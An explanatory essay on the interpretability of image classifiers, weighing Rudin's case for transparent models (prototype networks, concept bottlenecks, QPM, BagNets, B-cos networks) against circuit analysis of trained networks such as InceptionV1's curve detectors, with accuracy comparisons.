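# Reverse engineering vision networks as an alternative to transparent vision models

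## Two ways to know what a vision model computes

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "sports car". Developers choose its architecture and training procedure, but they don't write its rules. Training adjusts the network's weights, usually millions of numbers, until the scores fit a large collection of labelled pictures. A classifier can pass its tests and still depend on something its developers never intended. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes how Zech and colleagues noticed that their X-ray network was picking up the word "portable" in the images, which refers to the equipment and has no medical content. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models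 that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.

A test set reveals such a dependence only if it includes pictures that break the pattern, such as fish without fishermen. People who need assurance therefore have reason to ask how a model gets its scores. Assurance here means justified confidence, open to checking by others, that the model will behave as required, including on inputs nobody has tested. Developers can either build a transparent model, whose form lets a person follow how its output comes from its input, or train whatever network scores best and then reverse engineer it neuron by neuron and connection by connection, which is called circuit analysis.

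### From pixels to a class score

The older of the two common architectures is the convolutional network. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels enters it as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The first layer slides a set of small weight grids over the picture. At every position it multiplies the numbers under the grid by the weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero, so that each grid produces a map of where its pattern occurs. The next layer does the same to these maps, and so on. If $h_i(p)$ is the activation of map $i$ at position $p$, then map $j$ in the following layer has the activation

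$$h_j(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_i \sum_d W_{ij}(d)\, h_i(p+d)\Big)$$

where $d$ runs over the cells of the grid (5 by 5, say), $W_{ij}(d)$ are the weights and $b_j$ is a constant. A positive weight means that activity in map $i$ at that offset excites map $j$; a negative weight means that it inhibits it. Near the end, the network typically averages each map over the whole picture, and a weighted sum of the averages gives the score for each class. One such map, or channel, counts as a *neuron*. InceptionV1, a Google classifier that the early circuit researchers took apart, has a neuron that responds to dog heads whichever way the dog is facing.

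A vision transformer handles the picture as a set of tiles. A typical one cuts the picture into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each square into a vector of several hundred numbers, adds information about the square's position, and puts one extra vector alongside to gather evidence for the classification. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, attention heads carry information from some squares to others, and an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, here a small network of two layers) processes every vector separately; a neuron in a transformer is one hidden element of an MLP. Heads and MLPs never overwrite a vector. They read it and add their output to it, so that each vector is a running sum, the *residual stream*:

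$$x_{L} = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left(a_\ell + m_\ell\right)$$

Here $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what the heads and the MLP of block $\ell$ add. An early head might add a signal for "wheel" to the stream of one square, and an MLP six blocks later could use it there. Each class score is a weighted sum of the rescaled numbers in the extra vector's final stream, so a researcher can split the score for "car" into contributions from separate heads and MLPs.

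A *feature* is a property of the image that the network represents, such as the presence of a floppy ear. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that launched circuit analysis, identifies features with directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. The simplest direction is a single neuron. A *circuit* is a set of features, together with the weights between them, that researchers think produces some behaviour. For example, a car neuron in InceptionV1 draws on window features in the upper part of its input grid and wheel features in the lower part, so it responds to windows above wheels.

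A network's weights show which influences are possible. To find out which ones matter on actual pictures, researchers change the network's activations as it runs. *Ablation* switches a component off, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Researchers might switch off the wheel neurons, for example, and measure how far the score for "car" falls. *Activation patching* replaces an activation with the one from another input. Researchers might run the network on a photograph of a boat, insert the wheel neurons' activations from a photograph of a car, and check whether the score for "car" goes up. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) includes both tests in its account of representation, which it takes from the philosopher Harding. On this account, activations represent a property only if they correlate with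 it, removing the information harms the model's performance, and inserting it where it does not belong makes the model err in a predictable direction.

*Faithfulness* is how much of the behaviour remains when only the circuit is left working. One measure divides the circuit's probability for a label by the full network's. If the full network gives "car" a probability of 0.80 and the circuit alone gives it 0.72, faithfulness is 90 percent. Another measure counts the pictures on which the circuit and the full network choose the same label. The two measures can give quite different figures for the same circuit, so a faithfulness figure is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

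### Rudin's case for transparent models

In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued against keeping an opaque model and building a second, simpler one to explain it, a practice that had spread through machine learning by the late 2010s. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin wrote. Call the opaque model $f$ and the explanation $g$. If $g$ matched $f$ completely, people could use $g$, which they understand, and the problem would have an interpretable solution. So if $f$ is beyond understanding, an understandable $g$ must differ from it on some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has no good reason to trust either model.

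Even if two models agree on their outputs, they may compute them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its outputs, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in such data, so an imitation can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS does not. Saliency maps, which are used to explain image classifiers, also leave out what the network did with the pixels they highlight. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

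Rudin calls it a myth that transparent models are much less accurate, and for tables of meaningful variables the evidence for her view is good. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of model on a credit-default dataset from the scoring company FICO. Accuracies ranged from 69.7 to 73.8 percent, with error margins of about two points, and an interpretable model scored highest. They argue that when the outcome is partly random, complicated models overfit, so the analyst has to use simpler classes of model, and a large share of the models in those classes perform about equally well. Statisticians call this abundance the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film with its four accounts of one killing. When many different models are nearly as good as the best one, some of them are likely to be simple enough to understand.

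Pictures fit this reasoning badly, which is why people so often call perception the exception. A person's age means something by itself and a single pixel does not. Sparsity, the usual route to a readable model, is therefore no help: nobody would call a classifier interpretable because it used only four pixels. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points to another difference, that tables have no spatial structure among their columns for a neural network to exploit, whereas images are full of it. And the labels are hardly random. If a picture contains a chair, it always contains a chair, as Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, puts it, granting that "unimaginably complex" networks dominate computer vision and that the theory of simple-but-accurate models depends on noise. (Noise is not the only road to the Rashomon effect.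 On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the classes lie so far apart that almost any method works. Few practical vision tasks are that easy.)

Rudin nevertheless denies that vision is an exception. She argued in the 2018 article that some forms of interpretability could be added to vision models without loss of accuracy, and Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, extended the claim to the hardest benchmarks. Their leading example is the prototype network, which compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and adds up the similarities. It might, for example, match a bird's head to the head of a clay-coloured sparrow in a training picture. A second family of models uses named concepts. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, describe how such a model first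 extracts concepts such as "animal", "furry" and "short muzzle" and then classifies the picture as a cat from those alone.

However, Rudin and colleagues use "interpretable" differently for tabular data and for images. They prefer tabular models whose full calculation a person can understand, but for images they ask for a visual understanding of the intermediate steps. A network can meet the standard for images while much of its arithmetic stays opaque. How much stays opaque matters as much as accuracy in judging whether Rudin is right about vision.

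### Reading the model itself

Circuit analysis instead studies the trained network as it is, so it loses no accuracy and doesn't need a second model to imitate the network. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the name of the wider field, mechanistic interpretability, to the work of Olah's group. It quotes the term's first explicit definition, from 2021, which compares the task to that of a programmer turning a compiled binary back into readable source code. The comparison is apt in one respect, because a network's weights, like a binary's instructions, can all be inspected, but their meaning has to be worked out.

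Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat reverse engineering as a third variety of interpretability, alongside models that are interpretable by design and explanations added after the fact. Sharkey and colleagues draw similar lines, based on the questions researchers in each tradition ask. Researchers use attribution methods such as saliency maps to answer "why did my model make this particular decision?", while those in the mechanistic tradition want to know how the model solves a whole class of problems. The strongest point in favour of the mechanistic approach is that its claims can be proved wrong. Olah and colleagues argue that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. They report that one can read algorithms off the weights of InceptionV1, and their main example is neurons that detect curves.

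Rudin's objection, in its original form, does not apply to circuits. Rudin defines an explanation as "a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of the behavior" of the black box, whereas a circuit is part of the network itself, made up of its own neurons and weights. In the COMPAS case, the imitation used a variable that the original may never have used. That mistake cannot happen in the same way with a circuit, because every connection in it exists in the network.

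The dilemma returns when we consider the size of an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, counts a complete record of the network's arithmetic on one picture as a valid explanation, since it is perfectly accurate, but not a good one, because it compresses nothing and treats every input separately. To get something a person can hold in mind, the researcher has to leave parts out. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that even around their best-understood neurons there are many smaller weights whose role they do not know. And if someone switches off everything outside the circuit and runs what is left, a smaller function is standing in for a larger one. Rudin's objection that an explanation that is right 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent then applies in full.

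There is reason to expect a simplified version of a finished network to lose accuracy. The network's outputs are noise-free labels from a complicated function, and Rudin and colleagues expect simplicity to reduce accuracy in that situation. But a circuit researcher, unlike someone who builds an imitation, still has the part that was left out. Anyone with access to the network can switch that part back on, measure what it contributes and look for the pictures on which it matters.

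Labels are the other weak point, because a label such as "wheel detector" is a human interpretation of the model's weights. A neuron that responds to fur texture and one that responds to dogs' bodies will fire on many of the same photographs, so if a researcher calls the fur neuron a dog detector, inspecting those photographs won't reveal the error. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) reports a deeper doubt, that a unit may be active whenever a concept is present and still lack the causal role the concept would have in human reasoning. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists separating true mechanisms from "human-imposed narratives" among the field's key challenges.

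A network's behaviour may also have more than one correct explanation. In the experiments of *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), several different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could support several interpretations. This is a problem for anyone who wants to present a single mechanism to a regulator, but less so for someone who only wants to know whether a given component matters, since they can test that directly by ablating it.

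Circuits are parts of the network rather than imitations of it, so the objection does not rule out circuit analysis in advance. It does apply to how researchers choose which parts to include in a circuit and how they describe what those parts do. Experiments can test whether a particular selection or description is good enough.

### What assurance would require

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as breaking the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. For assurance, it helps to divide the validation into four questions. Is the description of each part right? Does the described part account for the behaviour? Does this hold on new inputs? Can an outsider check it?

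A description of a neuron can be wrong because the neuron responds to more than the description covers. Olah and colleagues found what they call a *polysemantic neuron* in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Anyone who had looked only at its cat pictures would have confidently mislabeled it. A description can also be wrong because two features often appear together, as fur and dogs do, and the label names the wrong one. Researchers can test rival labels by constructing pictures that separate them and by examining the weights, which show what feeds into the neuron and what uses its output.

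Even if the labels on ten neurons are correct, those neurons may not produce the score. Ablation, patching and faithfulness measurements can test whether they do, but the standard they apply can be too weak. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish *behavioural* faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from *explanatory* faithfulness, where the explanation also matches the model's internal activations layer by layer. Only explanatory faithfulness rules out a COMPAS-style coincidence. How close the match must be depends on the use. A rough account is enough for a developer who wants to nudge a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical model needs a precise one. Olah and colleagues concede that rigour limits them to small claims about pieces of a network, which fall far short of explaining its overall behaviour.

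It is hardest to be sure how a model handles new inputs, and a good test score does not provide that assurance. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call a model interpretable to a user if the user, given the same inputs in human terms, reasons to the same result. They note that confirming this on a sample guarantees nothing about other inputs, and that checking every input is infeasible. A black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels has $2^{100}$ possible states, about $10^{30}$, and checking them all at a million per second would take some 40 quadrillion years. They propose reasoning instead over a few concepts that keep all the information relevant to the task. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations. But somebody must first show that the concepts do keep that information, and there is no guarantee that they will in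 a network that was not trained to use them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to all methods applied after training, including sparse autoencoders, arguing that they may succeed but that nothing in ordinary training guarantees it.

Whether outsiders can check what a vision model computes depends on access as much as on science. Rudin distinguishes two kinds of black box: functions too complicated for people to understand and functions their owners keep secret. Circuit analysis can only help with the first kind. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) notes that circuit analysis methods need activations from running the network, access to its internal states, or both. A hospital that sends scans to a vendor's server and gets back only a diagnosis therefore cannot repeat any of the experiments. A transparent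 model on the same server is no easier to inspect unless the vendor returns its reasoning along with the diagnosis. An outsider who has the weights can rerun an ablation and compare the numbers. Rechecking a neuron's label is harder, because two careful people can look at the images that most activate the neuron and give it different names.

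## How accurate transparent vision models are, and how much of each is transparent

Researchers can test Rudin's claim that vision models can be made interpretable without losing accuracy. They usually take a *backbone*, the deep network that turns pixels into features, put a transparent classifier on top, and compare the result with a conventional classifier on the same backbone. Many test on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Others use smaller "fine-grained" collections that cover one kind of thing, such as CUB (200 species of bird) or Stanford Cars (196 models of car). Accuracy below means the share of test pictures for which the correct label gets the highest score, and differences are in percentage points.

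In most of these comparisons, the backbone is an ordinary opaque network with tens of millions of weights, and only the part after it is transparent.

### Prototype networks

Chen, Li and colleagues, Rudin among them, introduced ProtoPNet, the first of the prototype networks, in 2019. Its backbone turns a picture into a coarse grid, say 7 by 7, with a vector $z_p$ at each position $p$. The network also stores a handful of prototypes $q_j$ for every class. These are vectors of the same length, and during training the developers periodically move each one onto the nearest vector from a real training picture, so that there is always a patch of a photograph to show for it. The score for class $c$ is

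$$s_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\,\max_p\, \log\frac{\lVert z_p-q_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z_p-q_j\rVert^2+\varepsilon}$$

where $w_{cj}$ is the weight of prototype $j$ for the class and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. The logarithm is large when some position in the picture nearly coincides with the prototype. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, a squared distance of 0.01 adds about 4.6 before weighting, and a squared distance of 1 adds only 0.7.

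A person can read off which prototypes matched, where they matched, and how much each match added to the score, but not why the backbone placed two patches close together. The patches might share a colour, a texture, or something no human would notice. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies that found differences between the similarities such networks compute and the ones people see. The box drawn on the picture is also misleadingly small, because by the last layers of a deep convolutional network, the vector at one grid position depends on a much larger area than the square it stands for.

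ProtoPNet is less accurate than a plain network. *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) lists it at 79.2 percent on cropped CUB pictures and 86.1 percent on Stanford Cars when its backbone is ResNet-34, the 34-layer member of the ResNet family of convolutional networks. The plain ResNet-34 gets 82.4 and 92.6. Later designs recovered most of the lost accuracy. ST-ProtoPNet, for instance, reaches 83.5 and 91.4 with the same backbone.

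The strongest recent result comes from Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*. Their network gives each class five output channels of its own. At every position of the grid, all the channels compete through a softmax, which makes their values add up to one, and each channel then keeps only its highest value anywhere in the picture, $s_k$. The network scales the list of these values to length one and measures its distance from a fixed direction for each class. Because the class directions are equally long and at right angles to one another, the prediction reduces to

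$$\hat y = \arg\max_c \sum_{k \in B_c} s_k$$

where $B_c$ is the set of five channels belonging to class $c$. Anyone can check that sum by hand. On the other hand, OPAL gives up ProtoPNet's link to the training pictures. Its prototypes are fixed axes, and the patches displayed beside them are examples that happen to excite the same channel.

Carretero and colleagues combined OPAL with nine convolutional backbones and tested each on five fine-grained datasets. OPAL matched or beat the plain backbone's accuracy in 39 of the 45 backbone-dataset pairs, with an average gain of 2.94 points and no loss greater than 1.0 point. Taken at face value, these results support Rudin's view that transparent models need not be less accurate, at least for fine-grained recognition.

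There are reasons to discount OPAL's gain somewhat. About four fifths of the total comes from birds and cars, the two datasets where the plain networks did poorly. On pets, dogs and flowers, the average gain is below one point. After 30 epochs (passes through the training pictures), the plain ResNet-50 scored 72.6 on birds and 71.9 on cars. Norrenbrock and colleagues get 86.6 and 92.1 with the same architecture by training for 150 epochs, cropping the bird pictures to the bird and keeping a finer grid. OPAL's ResNet-50 scores lower than theirs on both, at 80.8 and 84.3. So OPAL may largely be a better way to train a network quickly, which is useful but is a different claim.

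Carretero and colleagues' experiments removing one ingredient at a time support the same conclusion. A version with the fixed class directions, but without the competition between channels or the single-location rule, still beat the plain ConvNeXt-Tiny (a modern convolutional network) on all five datasets. Versions with the single-location rule but without the fixed directions lost 9.86 points of accuracy on average. The single-location rule, which makes the evidence easy to locate, seems to reduce accuracy, and the fixed directions make up for the loss.

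Full ImageNet has been harder for this family. Borycki and colleagues know of only one earlier prototype method that works on it, InfoDisent, which keeps a pretrained backbone and replaces the final classifier. With a ResNet-50 backbone, InfoDisent reaches 67.8 percent accuracy, 13 points below the original network's 80.8 percent. With the much larger ConvNeXt-L, it reaches 82.8 percent, only 1.6 points below the original's 84.4 percent.

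EPIC, their own method, loses nothing, for a reason that says a good deal about the whole family. It inserts an invertible matrix $U$ after the backbone and cancels it in the final layer. If $v$ is the vector of averaged features and $A$ the matrix of class weights, then

$$Av = (AU^{-1})(Uv)$$

so every score comes out as before. The developers train $U$ alone, choosing it so that the pictures that most excite a channel excite the other channels as little as possible. Each channel then has a fairly coherent set of example patches, and a user gets prototype explanations for a network that computes the same function as the day before. Parity is no achievement here, because the opaque part is untouched and the last layer is merely in new coordinates.

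Borycki and colleagues asked 60 participants per dataset to judge from EPIC's explanations whether a prediction was right. On birds, participants accepted 61 percent of the correct predictions but recognized only 29 percent of the wrong ones as wrong. A separate test showed participants the explanations for the two leading classes and asked which class the network had chosen. They answered correctly 55 percent of the time on birds and 57 percent on ImageNet; guessing would give 50 percent. With ProtoPNet's explanations, the score on birds was 51.5 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. People who could follow a model's reasoning from its explanations should do far better on this second test.

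### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model forces the decision through a list of named properties. In the original version, from 2020, annotators marked which concepts each training picture contained, and the network learned to predict those marks before it predicted the label. Annotation is expensive, so most recent versions use CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. CLIP has an image encoder $I$ and a text encoder $T$, whose outputs are vectors in a shared space. A language model proposes the concepts $c_1, \dots, c_M$, and the calculation is

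$$s_k = I(x)\cdot T(c_k), \qquad y_c = \sum_{k=1}^{M} W_{ck}\, s_k$$

The number $s_k$ measures how well picture $x$ matches the phrase $c_k$, and $W_{ck}$ is the learned weight of that concept for class $c$. A person can inspect the concepts, their scores and their weights, and can correct a wrong score to see how the label changes. But they cannot see how the image encoder computed $I(x)$, so they cannot tell why a photograph matches "red crown".

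*Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (Jiang, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to repeatedly revise the list of concepts, dropping unhelpful ones and adding new ones for classes the classifier confused. The experiments used the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP and six datasets, including CUB, CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and Food-101. The resulting model beat earlier concept bottlenecks with lists of similar length by about 6 points, but trailed *linear probing*, a plain linear classifier on the same image vectors, by 3.45 points.

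One of their side experiments shows that some of the accuracy in this family of models comes from using concepts in ways that are false as English. The language model also marked some pairings of concept and class as factually impossible, and the classifier could not use them. Without this restriction, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 74.6 to 77.0 percent, but an interpretability score fell from 79 to 40. The score is based on GPT-4-turbo's answers to questions about whether the listed concepts are true of a class and distinguish it from others. On flowers and pets, the restriction barely reduced accuracy, so its effect varies a lot with the task.

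Jiang and colleagues also report that a bottleneck made of 512 random words classifies well, which the algebra nearly guarantees. CLIP ViT-B/32 describes a picture with 512 numbers, $z = I(x)$. Stack the vectors of 512 random words into a square matrix $T$, and the concept scores are $s = Tz$. Unless the word vectors are linearly dependent, $T$ has an inverse, so for any linear classifier $V$ on the original numbers, setting $W = VT^{-1}$ in the bottleneck gives the same class scores, $Ws = Vz$. This is the same cancellation as in EPIC. A long enough list of concepts can preserve all the information in $z$ whatever the words mean, and high accuracy is then no evidence that the names describe what the model uses. The concepts can also be wrong when the label is right. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a cat picture from which a method extracts "vehicle" as one of the concepts.

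Shorter lists leave less room for this, and human reviewers also need them. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a large pool of unnamed features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a backbone's activations into many candidate concepts. It trains an opaque classifier as a teacher, then repeatedly finds the pictures on which the bottleneck's predictions differ most from the teacher's and adds the concept that best accounts for the difference. With about 145 concepts, the bottleneck averages 0.4 points below the teacher across six image datasets. An automated agent then names the selected concepts by testing them on generated and edited pictures.

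The model can also stop early, adding concepts in a fixed order only until it is confident enough. It needed two concepts to pass 90 percent confidence on a picture of a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95 percent on a difficult picture of a polar bear. Hard tasks still need many concepts. When classifying seven kinds of skin lesion, the model reached only 90 percent of its own full accuracy with 135 concepts.

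This is about as good as concept bottlenecks get at present, though Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves problems open. Their procedure chooses concepts that reproduce the teacher's behaviour, so if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the bottleneck will copy it. They hope that a person reviewing a short list of concepts would notice. That seems plausible for a shortcut with a recognisable name, such as "fingers" for a fish, but less so for one hidden inside a concept with an innocent name. People have not yet checked the automatically assigned names. The datasets are also small. The largest has 102 classes, and four of the others are selections of 10 to 20 classes from ImageNet.

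### Five features per class

QPM, the model of Norrenbrock and colleagues, skips the names and makes the last layer as simple as possible. The backbone produces 50 features, and each class consists of exactly five of them. The scores are

$$y = W^{*} f^{*}$$

where $f^{*}$ holds the 50 feature values and $W^{*}$ contains only zeros and ones. A class score is thus the plain sum of five numbers. There are about 2.1 million ways to pick five features out of 50, which leaves plenty of room to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own combination.

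Norrenbrock and colleagues train a conventional network, then use an optimiser to choose five features for each class. The chosen features should correlate with the classes they serve, differ from one another and respond to compact regions of the picture, and no two classes may have the same five. On ImageNet this takes roughly 11 hours. They then hold the assignment fixed and retrain the backbone to fit it. The retraining matters a great deal. An older method that keeps the features of a finished ResNet-50 and allows five per class gets 58.0 percent on ImageNet, compared with 74.2 for QPM and 76.1 for the opaque ResNet-50. The gap between QPM and the opaque model is 1.5 points on CUB and 0.3 on Stanford Cars. In *IViT*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied a similar selection to a vision transformer that distinguishes six skin diseases and report 93.8 percent accuracy, 0.21 points below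 the opaque version.

QPM's class definitions apply to every picture, whereas a prototype explanation covers only one, so a person can use the definitions to predict mistakes. In one trained model, "Rottweiler" and "Doberman" share four features and differ in a fifth that responds to the head. One would expect the model to confuse the breeds when the head is out of view, and Norrenbrock and colleagues show it labeling a Doberman as a Rottweiler in such a picture. Assurance requires predictions like this about new inputs, and none of the other designs here supports them as directly.

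In the ImageNet version, the readable layer contains 5,000 ones, but more than 23 million backbone weights, which are not readable, determine the 50 numbers it adds up. Norrenbrock and colleagues think some of these 50 features are probably polysemantic. If the "head" feature also responds to some collars, for example, a reader who takes it to mean only heads can mispredict the model's output, even though the class definition still describes the arithmetic exactly.

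### Tracing a score back to the pixels

Two designs try to carry the account all the way down to the picture. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge published BagNets in 2019. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its wide filters narrowed, so that no feature can depend on more than a small patch, 33 by 33 pixels in the largest version. Each patch $p$ gets its own score $e_c(p)$ for each class, and the class score is the average over all $P$ patches:

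$$s_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} e_c(p)$$

The resulting map of votes is exact, since nothing outside a patch can influence that patch's vote. It also exposes shortcuts well, such as identifying fish by the fishermen's fingers. But the network that turns a patch into votes is still deep and opaque. Averaging the votes also discards the arrangement of the patches, so the model cannot distinguish a face from the same features in the wrong places.

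This makes BagNets less accurate. Brendel and Bethge use an easier standard that counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the five highest scores. By that standard, the 33-pixel version reaches 87.6 percent on ImageNet, compared with about 93 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50.

B-cos networks let information from the whole picture mix, and change the arithmetic of each unit instead. In place of the usual weighted sum of an input $x$ with weights $w$, a B-cos unit computes

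$$f(x; w) = |\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}\; \hat w^{\top} x$$

where $\hat w$ is $w$ scaled to length one and $B$ is usually 2. For an input of length one that points the same way as $w$, the output is 1, just as in a linear unit with weights of length one. At an angle of 60 degrees the linear unit would give 0.5 and the B-cos unit gives 0.25. Training therefore favours weights that line up closely with patterns that occur in the pictures. There are no added constants either, so each layer amounts to multiplying its input by a matrix that depends on the input, and the whole network collapses into one such matrix:

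$$y(x) = W(x)\,x$$

Each class score is then an exact sum of contributions from the pixels, and the row of $W(x)$ for a class can be printed as a colour image. Conventional networks with simple activation functions can be reduced in the same way, apart from a leftover constant, but the resulting matrix is hard for people to interpret. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, measured the difference with a pointing test. They put nine pictures of different classes in a grid and checked how much of the evidence for each class fell on the right picture. The share was 21 percent for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 88 percent after conversion to B-cos form and retraining. An even spread would give 11 percent. This result partly addresses Rudin's complaint about saliency maps that look the same for a husky and a flute.

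$W(x)$ is limited because it describes only one picture. Changing some pixels changes the matrix, so a pixel's contribution of 0.3 does not mean that the score would drop by 0.3 without it. The matrix also doesn't show how the layers produced it. A developer with a thousand of these matrices has an accurate record of each past decision, but still has to guess the rule that will govern the next one.

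B-cos networks have been nearly as accurate as conventional ones from the start. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) reported small losses, 1.1 points in one case. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) found that, under a standard training schedule, losses on ImageNet ranged from 0.2 points for a ResNet-50 to 2.0 for the worst convolutional model. With a long schedule, a ResNet-152 reached 80.2 percent. Arya and colleagues then showed that an already trained network can be converted and retrained, which avoids much of the training needed to start from scratch. Of their twelve converted ImageNet models, five were more accurate than the original, one was equal and six were less accurate, with an average difference close to zero.

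The comparison again depends on how strong the opaque model is. Arya and colleagues converted two versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in training. The older one scores 76.1 percent, and its B-cos version 76.5. The newer one, trained longer and with more varied distortions of the training pictures, scores 80.9, and its B-cos version only 77.3. The better training raised the opaque network's score by almost five points but the transparent one's by less than one. A transparent model that matches a 2015-style baseline may therefore not match a well-trained one, although the B-cos vision transformers in the same study, up to the size called ViT-L, scored within a point of their originals.

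### The gaps side by side

The table separates models where only the last step is readable from models that let a person trace a score to the pixels or patches that produced it. The last three entries are networks that circuit researchers have reverse engineered, and these have no transparent version for comparison.

| Model | Dataset and backbone | Transparent | Opaque | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
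| **Last step readable** | | | | | |
| OPAL (prototypes) | CUB, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 85.6 | 84.2 | +1.4 | Carretero and colleagues |
| InfoDisent (prototypes) | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 67.8 | 80.8 | −13.0 | Borycki and colleagues |
| InfoDisent (prototypes) | ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 82.8 | 84.4 | −1.6 | Borycki and colleagues |
| Conditional concept bottleneck | Six datasets, CLIP ViT-B/32 | – | – | −3.45 (average) | Jiang and colleagues |
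| AnyBottle (concepts) | Six datasets, CLIP-based backbone | – | – | −0.4 (average) | Stammer and colleagues |
| QPM (five features) | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 74.2 | 76.1 | −1.9 | Norrenbrock and colleagues |
| **Traceable to pixels or patches** | | | | | |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | ImageNet, ResNet-50, right label in top five | 87.6 | about 93 | about −5 | Brendel and Bethge |
| B-cos, converted | ImageNet, ResNet-50 (newer training) | 77.3 | 80.9 | −3.6 | Arya and colleagues |
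| B-cos, converted | ImageNet, ViT-B | 75.3 | 75.3 | 0.0 | Arya and colleagues |
| **Analysed by circuit researchers** | | | | | |
| InceptionV1 | ImageNet | – | about 70 | – | PyTorch model library |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | – | 75.3, or above 80 with more pretraining | – | Arya and colleagues for 75.3 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | ImageNet, no training on its labels | – | about 67 | – | OpenCLIP |

Most of the models that nearly match the accuracy of opaque networks are in the first group. This is unsurprising, because an opaque backbone extracts the features, and a simple last layer loses little accuracy if those features are good or if the developers can retrain them to suit it. B-cos networks are the exception. They also come close in accuracy, and their outputs can be traced completely to the pixels, but each explanation covers only one picture. No model in the table combines competitive accuracy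 with a general rule that a person can follow from pixels to label. So it is fair to say that transparent models fall short on images, though more in transparency than in accuracy.

The networks studied in circuit analysis, shown in the bottom rows, are less accurate than one might expect. OpenCLIP, an openly released counterpart of CLIP, scores low partly because it picks labels by comparing pictures with text and was never trained on ImageNet's own labels. InceptionV1, which dates from 2014, was trained on those labels, but QPM and the B-cos networks built on ResNet-50 still beat it by four to seven points. The best opaque classifiers passed 90 percent on ImageNet in 2021, well above everything in the table.

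Reverse engineering doesn't reduce a network's accuracy, but this is an advantage only if the methods work on networks more accurate than the transparent ones. InceptionV1 isn't more accurate. A developer satisfied with its 70 percent accuracy could instead use a B-cos network that is more accurate and shows exactly which pixels contributed to each score. The case for reverse engineering InceptionV1 therefore has to be that it can give an account of the rules inside the backbone that holds across images, which neither QPM nor B-cos provides.

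## Curve detectors: reading an algorithm from the weights

The most complete account so far of a mechanism inside a vision network covers about ten neurons, called curve detectors, in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, at its own orientation. A team at OpenAI began studying them in 2018. The online journal Distill published the results in a series of short articles and invited outsiders to help examine the network's roughly 10,000 neurons one at a time.

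The team chose curves for practical reasons. Researchers widely agreed that the first layers of a vision network detect edges, but many doubted that later layers contained anything as meaningful as an ear detector, and some thought that networks rely mostly on texture. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges. A computer can draw as many of them as needed, and the neurons that detect them are so few layers from the pixels that the team could trace every connection back to the image.

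Olah and colleagues used the curve detectors to support three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a network and that people can understand them. The second is that the weights between features form circuits, which people can understand too. The third, which they call *universality*, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. They modelled the list on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong. If universality is false, circuit research could continue, but researchers would have to start from scratch with every new network.

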